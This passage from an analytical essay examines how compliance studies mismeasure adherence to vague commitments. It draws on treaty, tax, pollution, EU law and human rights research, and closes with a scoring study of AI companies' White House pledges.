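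Vague wording may invite false findings of breach. When a company promises "appropriate" testing, a critic can nearly always argue that more testing would have been appropriate. If coders readily accept such arguments, a study can understate compliance with vague provisions instead of overstating it. Suppose the parties broke 20 of 200 vague provisions and kept 180, so that b is 0.10. With a detection rate of 0.20, the study records 4 of the real breaches. With a false-finding rate of 0.15, it also records 27 breaches that never happened. Recorded compliance is then 84.5 percent, although true compliance is 90 percent.

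Precise provisions could easily look better kept than vague ones even if the parties kept both equally well. With the same true breach rate, a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-finding rate of 0.01, recorded compliance with the precise provisions would be 90.1 percent. A reader would wrongly conclude that parties neglect their vague promises, which is the reverse of the error in the first example.

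The recorded rate is accurate only when false findings happen to cancel out missed breaches, which requires

f = b(1 − d) / (1 − b)

For these vague provisions, missed breaches and false findings cancel out when the false-finding rate is about 9 percent. A study overstates compliance if its rate is lower and understates it if its rate is higher. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how much proof a study requires. A study that requires strong proof will make few false findings but miss many breaches, while one that accepts critics' allegations, or treats a company's silence as breach, will make many false findings and miss few breaches.

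The correction would remove the bias if researchers knew d and f, but small errors in them can change the result a lot. In the example, the correct values give the true breach rate, (0.155 − 0.15) / (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.10. If the researchers had put the false-finding rate at 0.14 instead of 0.15, they would have estimated a breach rate of 25 percent. With 0.16, they would have got a negative number and known that one of their assumptions was wrong.

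*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. In a health study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had compared this type of test with a more reliable one and found that the rapid test wrongly flagged 1 of 32 people without HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The corrected figure was therefore very uncertain, even though the researchers had a laboratory test to check against, and compliance studies have no such test for whether someone took appropriate care.

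Edwards and colleagues add that researchers who compare two groups should use each group's own error rates, unless they have reason to think the rates are equal. To compare precise and vague provisions, researchers would therefore need a detection rate and a false-finding rate for each. The correction also fails when d equals f, because if coders are as likely to record a breach for a kept promise as for a broken one, the recorded breach rate will be the same however many promises the parties broke. That could happen with very vague text, if coders' verdicts depended more on their opinion of the company than on what it did.

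### When detection changes conduct

The formulas treat breach and detection as separate quantities, but a party that expects nobody to notice a breach has less reason to avoid one. Low detection could therefore raise the true breach rate as well as hide it. In the first worked example, the parties may have broken more of the vague provisions partly because they were unlikely to get caught.

The strength of this effect depends on why parties break their promises. Downs and colleagues describe a "managerial" school, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who held that states seldom break treaties on purpose. These scholars blamed ambiguous texts, limited capacity and social or economic changes that governments could not control. If they were right, better detection would prevent few breaches, since deterrence does not work on unintended ones. But Chayes and Chayes also thought that a high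 chance of discovery, even without sanctions, would deter a state considering a deliberate violation by reducing its expected gain. The same might hold for companies that make voluntary pledges, if they care about their reputations.

When breaches of vague provisions are harder to detect, deterrence is weaker and there are more breaches for researchers to find, so vague provisions do not necessarily look better kept. In Buechel and Muehlheusser's simplest example, the breach rate is one minus the detection rate. A detection rate of 0.90 for precise provisions gives a true breach rate of 10 percent and recorded compliance of 91 percent. A detection rate of 0.20 for vague provisions gives a true breach rate of 80 percent and recorded compliance of 84 percent. The vague provisions correctly look worse, but by only 7 percentage points when the true gap is 70. The ranking reverses only if the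 detection rate for vague provisions falls below 0.10. At 0.05, the study would record about 95 percent of the vague provisions as kept, although the parties had broken 95 percent of them.

Deterrence also makes it hard to interpret changes in recorded compliance over time. Suppose researchers get better access to companies and the detection rate for vague provisions rises from 0.20 to 0.50. In the same model, true compliance would rise from 20 to 50 percent as companies became more careful, while recorded compliance would fall from 84 to 75 percent. Anyone relying on the recorded rates would wrongly conclude that companies were getting worse at keeping their promises.

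## How cases that cannot be decided are coded

The formula for recorded compliance, 1 − bd, applies only where researchers count a provision as kept unless someone has proved a breach. Registers of fines and court judgments follow this rule by default because they list only breaches. Researchers who score every provision in a text often find cases that neither the wording nor the evidence settles, and they need not record those cases as kept. The premise that compliance studies count unproven breach as compliance therefore holds for only some coding rules.

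### One set of provisions, several rules

Suppose a company makes 20 precise promises and 20 vague ones. Researchers find that it kept 13 of the precise promises and broke 5, and they can't decide the other 2. Of the vague promises, they find that it kept 5 and broke 1, and they can't decide the other 14. These figures are invented, but we would expect this pattern if vague wording makes verdicts harder to reach.

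The researchers could count the undecided cases as kept, because nobody has shown a breach. They could count them as broken, because a company that makes a promise should be able to show that it kept it. They could also drop these cases from the calculation, or count each one as half kept.

| Rule for undecided cases | Precise provisions | Vague provisions | Which look better kept |
|---|---|---|---|
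| **Count as kept** | 75% | 95% | Vague, by 20 points |
| **Count as broken** | 65% | 25% | Precise, by 40 points |
| **Drop** | 72% | 83% | Vague, by 11 points |
| **Half credit** | 70% | 60% | Precise, by 10 points |

The company's conduct and the evidence about it are the same in every row. The choice of coding rule changes the rate for precise provisions by at most 10 points and the rate for vague ones by as much as 70, so it determines which group has the higher rate.

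Counting undecided cases as kept makes sense if the study will be used to punish someone, and counting them as broken may suit a customer who wants to know which promises are safe to rely on.

Half credit for undecided cases gives a company whose conduct is unknown the same score as one that did half of what it promised. It also pulls the score of any group with many undecided cases towards 50 percent, whatever the companies in it did.

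A fifth option is to report the undecided cases separately, as 5 kept, 1 broken and 14 undecided. Readers can then see that the researchers reached a verdict on fewer than a third of the vague promises. Explaining why each case was undecided also helps. If 9 of the 14 lacked evidence and 5 had unclear wording, an inspector with access to the company's files might settle the 9 but probably not the 5. The drawback is that this option gives no single compliance rate, and people who want a ranking may calculate a rate anyway.

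### The range that the evidence supports

Let q be the share of the undecided promises that the company actually kept. The true compliance rate is then

precise provisions: 0.65 + 0.10q

vague provisions: 0.25 + 0.70q

Since q must lie between 0 and 1, the true rate is between 65 and 75 percent for the precise promises and between 25 and 95 percent for the vague ones. Economists call limits like these bounds and associate them with Charles Manski, who worked out how much researchers can conclude from incomplete data without assuming anything about the missing part.

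Each rule in the table implicitly assumes a value for q. Counting undecided cases as kept sets q to 1, counting them as broken sets it to 0, and giving them half credit sets it to 0.5. Dropping them sets q to the share kept among the decided cases, which is 5 out of 6 for the vague promises.

The bounds do not show which group of promises the company kept better. The vague promises could be as much as 30 points ahead (95 against 65) or 50 points behind (25 against 75). If q is the same for both groups, the vague promises are ahead only when the company kept more than two thirds of the undecided promises.

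The width of each range is the share of cases that are undecided, so better evidence would narrow it. If an inspector settled 10 of the 14 cases, the range for the vague promises would shrink from 70 points to 20. Researchers can also narrow it with an assumption they are prepared to defend. For example, companies like to publicise the promises they keep, so a promise with no evidence either way may be less likely to have been kept than one with a clear record. If so, q is at most 5/6, and the upper limit for the vague promises falls from 95 to 83 percent.

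Dropping the undecided cases gives the same figure, which is correct only if the company kept the same share of undecided promises as of decided ones. If it kept 4 of the 14 undecided promises, its true rate for vague promises was 9 out of 20, or 45 percent, but a study that dropped them would report 83 percent. Dropping them can also make the rate look too low. If most of the evidence came from journalists who looked into the worst-sounding cases, the company may have kept most of the promises that nobody investigated.

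Dropping undecided cases is the right rule when there is no true answer about whether a provision was kept, as Hart would say of some borderline cases. If all 14 undecided promises were of this kind, the true compliance rate would be 5 out of 6, because only promises clear enough to keep or break would count toward it. The range from 25 to 95 percent still contains that figure, but it doesn't allow for mistakes in the cases the researchers did decide.

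### When coders write their own test

The remaining option is to replace the vague commitment with a question that coders can answer. "Appropriate care" might become "did the company take any visible step to test the product before release?" Coders can usually answer that from the company's website, so few cases stay undecided. But this standard is much easier to meet than the original promise, because a company could meet it by announcing a single afternoon of token testing.

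The difficulty of the test largely determines the result. If 12 of the 14 undecided promises pass a test that requires any visible step, the company's rate for vague promises is 85 percent. If only 3 pass a test that requires an outside audit, the rate is 40 percent, though the company may have taken good care without an audit. Both figures look more precise than a range from 25 to 95 percent, but the researchers know no more about how careful the company was. With an easy test, a study can count token steps as compliance even if it has no rule that favours the company in doubtful cases.

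The University of Toronto's scoring of G7 and G20 summit promises contains clear examples. In 2010 the G20's leaders agreed to accelerate "strong measures" to improve oversight of hedge funds, credit rating agencies and financial derivatives. The scoring guidelines, reproduced in the Global Governance Program's manual, give −1 to a country that implements no new measures and +1 to one that implements new policies on transparency and oversight in an internationally consistent and non-discriminatory way. The guidelines do not test whether the measures were strong or whether the country had accelerated anything.

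In 2024 the G20's leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the "swift, full, and effective implementation" of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, an international plan with four long-term goals and 23 targets for 2030. In *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, Wu and Kaur (2025) took "full" to mean all aspects of the framework, but their scoring rule counted strong action on three of the four goals as full compliance and set no standard for speed. Weak action on three goals was enough for partial compliance, and expressing support for other people's initiatives could count as weak action.

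Fifteen of the 21 members got full marks, including Argentina. The evidence in its favour included the transfer to Uruguay of six pumas rescued from wildlife traffickers. Wu and Kaur also recorded that President Javier Milei had ordered the country's withdrawal from climate negotiations, which they said directly contradicted the promise. Their rule gave +1 for strong action on three goals and −1 for acting directly against the commitment, but did not specify which score applied to a member that did both.

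Researchers who score vague text can hardly avoid substituting a more definite test for it. They can limit the damage by publishing the test before they collect evidence and by trying it on a few cases where all the facts are known. If informed people think the party broke its promise in some of those cases, but the test counts the promise as kept, the test is too easy to pass.

### Agreement between coders

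Frequent disagreement between coders who had the same evidence suggests that the text is vague. This sign is most useful when disagreement is recorded for each provision. If two coders disagree on 8 of 20 vague promises but only 1 of 20 precise ones, the wording is probably the cause. If they had searched for evidence separately, they might have disagreed because they found different documents.

The percentage of verdicts on which coders agree can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Two coders who each marked 95 percent of provisions as kept, entirely at random, would agree about 90 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

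κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The two random coders would score about zero.

Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose two coders find the same 14 of the 20 vague promises impossible to decide, and their instructions are to count such cases as kept. They will agree on all 20 promises, kappa will be 1, and the compliance rate will be 95 percent. If their instructions were to count undecided cases as broken, they would agree just as perfectly on a rate of 25 percent. Researchers can avoid this problem by treating "undecided" as a separate verdict and measuring agreement before they apply any default.

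A shared interpretation can produce agreement in the same way. The Global Governance Program wants one person, its director of compliance studies, to write the interpretive guidelines for all of a year's commitments to keep them consistent. This probably helps coders reach the same verdicts, but if the director reads a commitment too generously, they will all make the same mistake.

### Election pledges

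Researchers who study election promises, such as Thomson, Royed and colleagues, mostly avoid undecided cases by leaving out untestable statements. This is safer than dropping undecided cases at the end, because the researchers exclude a statement for its wording, before they check whether the party acted on it. If they filtered the company's 40 promises the same way, they would discard the vague ones and report that the company kept between 65 and 75 percent of the rest.

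Studies that leave out promises too vague to test cannot show whether vague commitments look better kept than they are. Leaving these promises out can also inflate the score of a party that words its hardest promises loosely. Suppose a party makes 20 testable promises and keeps 12 of them, or 60 percent. If it had worded 5 of the 8 broken promises too vaguely to test but acted the same way in office, researchers would have scored only 15 promises and found that the party kept 12, or 80 percent. Comparisons between parties are therefore more reliable if researchers also report how much of each manifesto they left out.

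### G7 and G20 promises

The Toronto researchers filter commitments too, but less strictly. Their manual requires some precision and allows them to favour commitments with reliable information available and scoring guidelines that are easy to write. They still select some loosely worded commitments. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) covers a pledge to "work together" to unlock the potential of artificial intelligence, share its benefits equitably and mitigate its risks.

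If coders have searched every source and found no evidence of either compliance or breach, the Global Governance Program tells them to give the member −1 and list the sources they searched. This counts the case as a breach rather than as compliance. According to the manual, members with less complete information are likely to get lower scores as a result. However, in its template for compliance reports, the Program tells coders to leave cases without available data out of the average. For the company's vague promises, the first instruction would give a compliance rate of 25 percent and the second 83 percent.

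Coders give the middle score, 0, for partial compliance, for work in progress whose results they can't judge yet, and for governments whose constitutions prevent them from complying. Published reports convert this score to 50 percent, so a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which of these applies.

Evidence about large governments is rarely missing altogether. The manual has a rule for cases with too much evidence, such as the 36 actions by the United States that fit a single commitment. Coders may stop listing actions once they have enough to justify full marks, which takes at least about eight. This favours broad promises, because a large government will nearly always have taken eight actions that fit such a promise.

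At the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, for example, the leaders promised to take actions that "support biological diversity and restore nature". In *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) gave all eight members full marks. That may well be accurate, since the promise required little more than some action.

The lowest score, 31 percent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for standards-based markets in critical minerals. The G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) came out on 31 October 2025, well within the period the researchers assessed, yet no member got full marks. One possible reason is that the promise was more detailed. The roadmap had to set minimum criteria and strengthen traceability, and the members also had to evaluate the effects on markets and work with many outside groups, so coders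 had more requirements to find unmet. The researchers also score each member separately, so a joint document may have earned individual governments little credit.

Treating missing evidence as failure also tends to lower early scores. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2026) covered roughly the first six months after the summit. By the final report, scores had risen for 12 of the 20 commitments and fallen for only one. Governments had had more time to act and researchers more time to find evidence, and the scores do not show how much each contributed to the changes.

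### Weak wording in the G7 and G20 scores

Commitments with weak verbs generally get lower scores from the Toronto coders, the opposite of what we would expect if loose wording hid breaches from them. The Global Governance Program classes verbs such as "pledge" as strongly binding and verbs such as "reiterate" and "support" as weakly binding. Its manual lists scores for 29 G20 commitments on climate change made between 2009 and 2018. The 13 with strong verbs average about 81 percent, and the 16 with weak verbs about 61 percent. The manual also describes a study by John Kirton and Jessica Rapson of more than 200 G20 commitments, in which verb strength predicted compliance better than any other factor they tested.

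The manual reports a much larger gap for the 2025 G7 commitments, with 78 percent compliance for strongly worded ones and 35 percent for weakly worded ones. Kirton, who wrote this part of the manual, treats verb strength as a measure of ambition and halves the scores of weakly worded commitments, so the 35 percent is not their actual compliance rate. The 20 commitments in the interim report averaged 75 percent, which means the eight weakly worded ones must have averaged about 70 percent before the halving, and the gap was about 8 points instead of 43.

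The strength of a verb is also a poor guide to vagueness. The biodiversity promise to "take actions" counts as strong, although almost any conservation work would satisfy it. "Develop a roadmap" counts as weak, even though anyone can check whether a roadmap exists. Kulik offers more direct evidence in *G7 France*, finding that the G7 gender equality commitments with the lowest compliance lacked specificity. The difference may be small, since commitments with features such as instructions for carrying them out averaged 76 percent compliance and those without averaged 73 percent.

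Governments may save strong and specific wording for things they already intend to do, in which case the higher scores reflect better conduct. The coding rule could also produce this pattern if evidence about loosely worded commitments is harder to find and coders treat its absence as failure. Researchers could check this by rescoring the same commitments with missing evidence counted as compliance, to see whether the loosely worded ones then scored higher than the others.

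## How hidden breach has been estimated in other fields

Researchers in several fields have looked for outside evidence of breaches missing from their records. Tax authorities have done this for decades to learn how much money they are losing. Political scientists have tried it with polluting factories and governments that mistreat prisoners. Most of this work is about hidden conduct, but research on European law and on an agreement about human rights agencies comes closer to the question of vague wording.

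### Income tax

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to measure evasion through its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, in which examiners audited a sample of tax returns in unusual depth. The sample included extra returns from groups that tend to evade more, such as farmers and people who run their own businesses, and the IRS weighted the results to represent all taxpayers. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, studied returns from four districts. Examiners found understated income on 66 percent of the 1982 returns and 64 percent of the 1985 returns, after weighting.

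Even these audits missed considerable evasion, which the IRS found in a 1976 study by having examiners recheck some returns using information records that the program's examiners did not normally see. From this study and some smaller ones on items such as tips, the IRS worked out multipliers for scaling up what its audits found. These ranged from 1.0, for items where examiners caught everything, to 3.28, for items where they caught less than a third.

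Feinstein did not rely on a second audit and compared the examiners with one another instead. The method, called detection-controlled estimation, which Feinstein had introduced in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), fits two equations at once. One predicts how much income a taxpayer hid, using facts such as the person's tax rate and whether they farmed. The other predicts what share of it the examiner found, using the examiner's identity and seniority and the number of extra forms on the return. In outline:

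hidden income = taxpayer's characteristics + chance (never below 0)

share found = features of the examiner and the case + chance (between 0 and 1)

recorded evasion = hidden income × share found

The data contain only recorded evasion, which, like the recorded breach rate bd, is a product of two unknowns. If an audit finds nothing, either the taxpayer was honest or the examiner missed everything. If it finds $500, the taxpayer may have hidden $500 or much more. The method works out how likely each possibility is for every return, then picks the equations that make the whole set of audit results most likely.

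Differences between examiners help to separate how much taxpayers evade from how much of it examiners detect. If two examiners audit similar taxpayers, and one finds an average of $900 of hidden income per return while the other finds $450, the second is probably half as good at finding evasion. If the same examiner finds twice as much on farmers' returns as on other people's, farmers probably hide more. In each year of Feinstein's data, 43 examiners had audited at least 15 returns, and the share of returns on which they found any evasion ranged from 25 percent to more than 90 percent.

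This works only if the researcher puts each factor in the right equation. A taxpayer's tax rate should affect how much they hide but not how well the examiner searches, and an examiner's identity can hardly affect a return filed before the audit. Other factors are harder to place. Feinstein assumed that the number of extra forms affects only detection, and found that examiners caught a larger share of the evasion on returns with more forms, although these should be harder to check. Examiners may try harder with complicated returns, but people who file them may also hide more, which would appear in the model as better detection.

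Comparing examiners also shows only their relative skill. The two in the example could be finding 90 and 45 percent of the evasion, in which case the average taxpayer hid $1,000, or 60 and 30 percent, in which case the average was $1,500. To estimate the actual detection rates, Feinstein assumed that the chance differences between taxpayers, and between audits, follow normal (bell-shaped) curves. Feinstein acknowledged that with one other mathematical form, these rates could not be estimated from the data at all. In practice, the method measures every examiner against the best ones in the data, whose estimated detection rates ranged from about 75 percent to over 90 percent in different versions of the model. Evasion that even the best examiners can't find may therefore be missing from the estimate.

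The average examiner's estimated detection rate was about 50 percent in both years. Differences in detection explained at least as much of the variation in recorded evasion as differences between taxpayers did. Each dollar of evasion that examiners found in 1985 implied $1.96 in total (90 percent confidence interval roughly $1.60 to $2.40). On this basis, Feinstein estimated the total "tax gap" for 1987 at $83.7 billion, while the IRS had estimated $84.9 billion using its older multipliers. Both totals used the same IRS figures for companies and people who filed no return, but the estimates for everyone else came from very different methods, so the agreement is encouraging.

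When Feinstein analysed hidden income and exaggerated deductions separately, examiners appeared to catch a smaller share of the exaggerated deductions than of the hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to check. Feinstein called this troubling and took it as a reason to interpret the absolute rates with care. Feinstein also assumed that examiners never make false findings of evasion.

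The IRS has since adopted detection-controlled estimation. Its National Research Program, which replaced the older audits in the early 2000s, also examines a random sample of returns, and the agency uses the method to add the income that examiners probably missed.

### Polluting factories

Konisky and Reenock (2013) used the same approach in *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice* to examine whether US officials overlook more pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods. States do most of the enforcement of the federal Clean Air Act, and they list the worst offenders as "high priority violators". The study covered about 40,000 plants a year from 2001 to 2004. A plant not on the list had either complied or escaped notice, so they used one equation to predict whether a plant violated the law and another to predict whether officials recorded the violation.

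To separate detection from conduct, Konisky and Reenock needed a variable that affects only detection. They used the rank of the official who signs off enforcement actions, which varies by state, and assumed that firms are largely unaware of it. They also assumed that the previous year's punishments could affect detection but not conduct. That seems harder to defend, since a fine could well change how a plant behaves.

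One study found that plants in areas with more Hispanic residents were more likely to violate the law and that officials were less likely to record their violations. An ordinary one-equation model counted the missed violations as compliance, so it showed a weaker link between the share of Hispanic residents and violations. Poorer areas showed the same pattern, but areas with more African American residents did not.

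Detection also depended on who made enforcement decisions. Konisky and Reenock estimated that a 10 percent rise in the Hispanic share of the population would be associated with nearly 140 more undetected violators nationally if top managers approved enforcement, compared with about 80 if field officers did. They suggest that managers have more reason to overlook violations because legislators and federal overseers judge agencies partly by their compliance rates. If so, the people who compile compliance records may also benefit when those records look good.

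These numbers are model estimates, and nobody reinspected the plants to check them. Most of the violations concerned pollution performance standards, which are fairly precise. The study is therefore evidence that officials miss breaches of precise rules too, but it does not show whether they miss more when the rules are vague.

### Changing standards in human rights records

Much of the data on torture and political killing comes from the annual reports of monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department, which researchers convert into scores for each country. In 2013 the political scientists Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink argued that these scores can get worse simply because monitors have more information. Christopher Fariss took the argument further in 2014. Linos and Pegram's *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016) summarises him as arguing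 that monitors have come to look harder for abuse and to classify more acts as abuse, which hides some of the progress governments have made.

A police force might torture 100 prisoners in one decade and 60 in a later decade, while monitors document 20 cases in the first and 30 in the second. The number of documented cases would rise by 50 percent although torture had fallen by 40 percent. If the monitors had also begun to count long periods of solitary confinement as torture, the record would look even worse.

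The second change is in what monitors count as a breach, not in how well they detect it. Vague wording makes this change easier. The word "torture" may or may not cover long solitary confinement, whereas a rule that set a limit of 15 days would leave monitors less room to change their minds. Linos and Pegram suggest that firm wording could help monitors grade consistently. When monitors read a loosely worded standard more strictly over time, the results are biased against governments, which look worse than they would have under the old reading.

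Fariss built a statistical model to correct for changes in the standard behind annual human rights reports. The model combines scores based on those reports with records of events such as mass killings. It assumes that the standard for the event records stayed the same, but allows the standard for the reports to shift. The uncorrected scores had shown no improvement in respect for human rights over about 35 years, while the corrected scores showed improvement. Earlier research had found no benefit from ratifying the UN Convention against Torture, but with the corrected scores, ratification was associated with better conduct.

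David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement came from the model's assumptions. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got the same upward trend, which suggests that the rare mass killings were producing it. When they let every indicator carry similar weight, the improvement disappeared. Fariss has defended the original finding. The tax estimates have a similar difficulty, because both models need a fixed point. Feinstein used the best examiners, and Fariss used the record of killings. A decline in mass killing is weak evidence about how often police beat prisoners.

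The human rights research makes a strong case that changes in monitoring can change the record, but it is less certain how much conduct itself has improved.

### Infringement cases in the European Union

The tax and pollution studies show that detection can distort a record, but neither compared precise provisions with vague ones. European Union law offers a closer comparison, because some of the member states' duties are much easier to judge than others. An EU directive sets requirements that each state must write into its own law by a deadline. The state must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of the national laws that do this. If the Commission believes a state has failed in its duties, it can open an infringement procedure, which starts with a formal letter and can end in a court judgment.

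Researchers have often used the number of these procedures to measure non-compliance. Hartlapp and Falkner (2008), in *Problems of Operationalisation and Data in EU Compliance Research*, object that this number mostly reflects what the Commission chooses to pursue. They could check this because they and their colleagues had already studied in detail how 15 states carried out six directives on working conditions, such as parental leave and working time, and had made their own judgement of whether the state complied in each of the 90 cases.

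The European Commission had opened procedures in only 60 percent of the cases where researchers found a breach. France and Italy faced a procedure for every breach, but the official record made compliance in Spain, Finland, Ireland and Sweden look noticeably better than it was. The researchers found six breaches of the directive on part-time work, and the Commission had opened no procedures for them, although its own report on the directive described most of the problems. An official blamed administrative inefficiency.

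The largest difference was between two kinds of duty. The Commission opened a procedure in 40 of the 42 cases where a state was late in notifying it of a new law, but in 22 of the 43 cases where a state's law got the content of the directive significantly wrong. The compliance rates below count each of the 90 cases as one chance to break each duty.

| Duty | Breaches found by researchers | Breaches pursued by the Commission | Compliance according to researchers | Compliance according to procedures |
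|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notify on time** | 42 | 40 | 53% | 56% |
| **Get the content right** | 43 | 22 | 52% | 76% |

The states broke the two duties about equally often, but someone who counted only the Commission's procedures would conclude that they were 20 points better at getting the content right than at meeting the deadline. This is a real example of the kind of error that unequal detection rates should produce.

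Hartlapp and Falkner attribute the difference to the work involved. Whether a state has notified the Commission is a yes-or-no question. To judge whether a national law matches a directive, officials need to know the country's language and legal system. The Commission has too few staff to do this for every law, so it often has to hire outside experts. It was also much slower with procedures about content, following its own timetable in only 1 of 22, compared with 31 of the 40 about notification.

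Some governments took advantage of the easier check by notifying the Commission of draft laws they never adopted, or of laws they knew were too narrow. The official record showed that these governments had met the deadline.

The comparison supports the idea that breaches of hard-to-judge duties go unrecorded more often, but Hartlapp and Falkner did not measure how vague each provision was, and comparing two long legal texts can be difficult even when both are precise. Their own verdicts also required judgement, since they overlooked minor errors and asked whether a law was essentially correct. Their study covers only social policy in the 1990s, and only what states wrote into law. It is harder still to observe whether employers then gave part-time workers their rights, and the Commission has no power to send its own inspectors.

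Thomson, Torenvlied and Arregui (2007), in *The paradox of compliance*, looked more directly at the freedom a text allows. They found that infringements were more likely when a state had disagreed with a directive and the directive gave it little discretion. But when directives gave states more discretion, states tended to take longer to write them into national law.

The first finding could mean that states with more discretion commit fewer breaches, or only that their breaches are harder to prove. In the second finding, states with more discretion did worse at meeting deadlines, and anyone can see a missed deadline, however much discretion the directive gives over content. This fits the idea that the infringement record makes these states look more compliant than they are, but the delay may also occur because a government with more options needs more time to choose between them.

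Hartlapp and Falkner criticise the study for using infringements to measure compliance without addressing possible bias in which cases the Commission pursues. The criticism matters especially for a finding about discretion, because if officials avoid cases they might lose, they will open fewer procedures over discretionary provisions even when states breach them just as often.

### An agreement with firm and flexible terms

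To test whether people comply less with flexible wording, researchers need conduct that anyone can see and provisions that differ in wording but not in difficulty. Such cases are rare because negotiators tend to use soft wording for the demands that governments dislike most. Linos and Pegram found one in the Paris Principles, non-binding recommendations from 1991 on how countries should design national human rights institutions. These institutions are independent agencies that investigate abuses, advise on laws or hear complaints from the public.

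The Principles came out of a three-day meeting in Paris of about 50 people from 35 countries. Most attended on behalf of existing agencies, campaign groups and international bodies, and few expected to produce a formal document. Four agency representatives, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft behind the scenes. The meeting adopted it without debate on the last day, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged two years later. Governments therefore had almost no chance to soften the parts they disliked.

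Linos and Pegram identified 22 features that can make such an agency effective. The Principles recommend eight of them in firm language, which is precise and has no options or conditions. They recommend another nine in flexible language, which is vague, optional or conditional, and do not mention the remaining five. For example, they firmly recommend that a constitution or law establish the agency, but provide only that it "may" hear complaints from individuals. A second scholar, sorting the features independently, classified 21 of the 22 the same way.

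The researchers then checked whether the firm features were easier. Agencies that existed before the meeting had, on average, 63 percent of the firm features and 64 percent of the flexible ones. The minutes showed about the same amount of controversy over each group. In a later survey, 36 experts rated the two groups as equally difficult to put into practice, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale. They rated the firm features as somewhat more important, but the Principles themselves might have influenced them.

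For 107 countries, law students recorded which features each agency had when it was founded, mainly from its founding documents. These documents are public, so a missing feature was equally easy to see whether the wording was flexible or firm. The table gives the estimated probability that an agency had a typical feature of each kind, for agencies founded before and after the Paris meeting.

| | Firm features, before | Firm features, after | Flexible features, before | Flexible features, after |
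|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All countries** | 65% | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| **Democracies** | 65% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| **Authoritarian states** | 65% | 81% | 64% | 44% |

Governments followed the flexible provisions less than the firm ones, even though both were equally visible. In agencies founded after the meeting, flexible features were no more common than features that the Principles left out altogether. Authoritarian governments distinguished most sharply between firm and flexible features. Linos and Pegram suspect that some of them compensated for the firm features they had to include by dropping others. If so, a flexible recommendation may have done more harm than good. They are more cautious about this part because it compares agencies that different countries founded at different times.

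Nearly every human rights agency in Latin America could hear individual complaints, but the one Chile created in 2009 could not. A government minister defended the omission by pointing out that the Paris Principles did not treat this power as essential. The UN's regional human rights representative objected that Chile's agency would be the only one in Latin America without it. Campaigners for a stronger agency had to argue against a strict reading of the Principles, because regional practice went beyond what the Principles required.

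A compliance study of the Principles could easily have given the opposite impression. Chile did not breach the provision on complaints, because an agency that "may" hear complaints is also allowed not to. If all the flexible provisions had worked this way, a coder would have recorded 100 percent compliance with them and about 78 percent with the firm ones. The study would have missed no breaches, even though governments did less of what the drafters wanted under the flexible provisions.

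For this reason, the study is better evidence about conduct than about hidden breach. It weakens the idea that governments behave better under flexible wording, at least when the tasks are equally difficult. It does not show how often people miss breaches of vague provisions, since everything it measured was public. It also groups vague provisions with optional and conditional ones, and most of the flexible recommendations in the Principles use the word "may". A provision that firmly required "adequate" powers could have had a different effect.

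Other factors could explain part of the result. The drafters knew little about the Latin American type of agency, led by a single ombudsman, so they were more likely to give its typical features flexible wording or none. Countries that copied the French or Australian type may have left those features out for reasons unrelated to wording. A network of human rights agencies also gave "A" grades to members that had all the features with firm wording. Linos and Pegram think this helped those features spread, so governments may have been responding to the grades as well as to the text. They add that flexible terms might work better in agreements that governments negotiate themselves, because governments may feel more committed to a text they helped write.

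## How scorings of AI companies' pledges treated missing evidence

Researchers who score AI companies' pledges can see little of what the companies do, so their results depend heavily on how they treat missing evidence. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever a company's own documents did not show that it had kept a promise. A zero could therefore mean that the company did nothing, acted but published nothing, or published too little to count.

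Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept the other seven without leaving any public evidence. They still thought it fair to judge companies by their disclosures, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies say they support transparency.

### Security measures that companies keep private

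The third White House commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy of it. The three indicators are whether a company stores its weights securely, has a program for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it for their jobs. The last is fairly precise, but outsiders can't see who has access, and a company that described its security in detail might help an attacker.

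The 16 companies earned 11 of the 48 available points. None of the 37 zeros was based on evidence that a company left its weights unprotected. IBM sells related security services to its clients, but it got three zeros because it did not clearly disclose that it used them in training its own models. Cohere said it gives access to its cloud infrastructure only to employees who need it. It still got a zero, because access to infrastructure is not the same as access to weights.

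Wang and colleagues report two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. The second matches the released scores, which total 11 out of 48 points. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that the researchers gave all three points by default because they did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Without those points, the average is 8 out of 48, or 17 percent. They also write in the abstract that 11 companies scored zero, which is true only if Palantir is one of them. The abstract therefore seems to be based on an earlier version of the scores.

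Neither average is ideal, because a company without such models has no weights to protect. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 points out of 45, so companies had published enough to earn credit in 18 percent of cases. If the other 37 cases are undecided, the true compliance rate could be anywhere from 18 to 100 percent. A study that counted unproven breach as compliance would have reported 100 percent, so the White House study had the opposite bias for this commitment.

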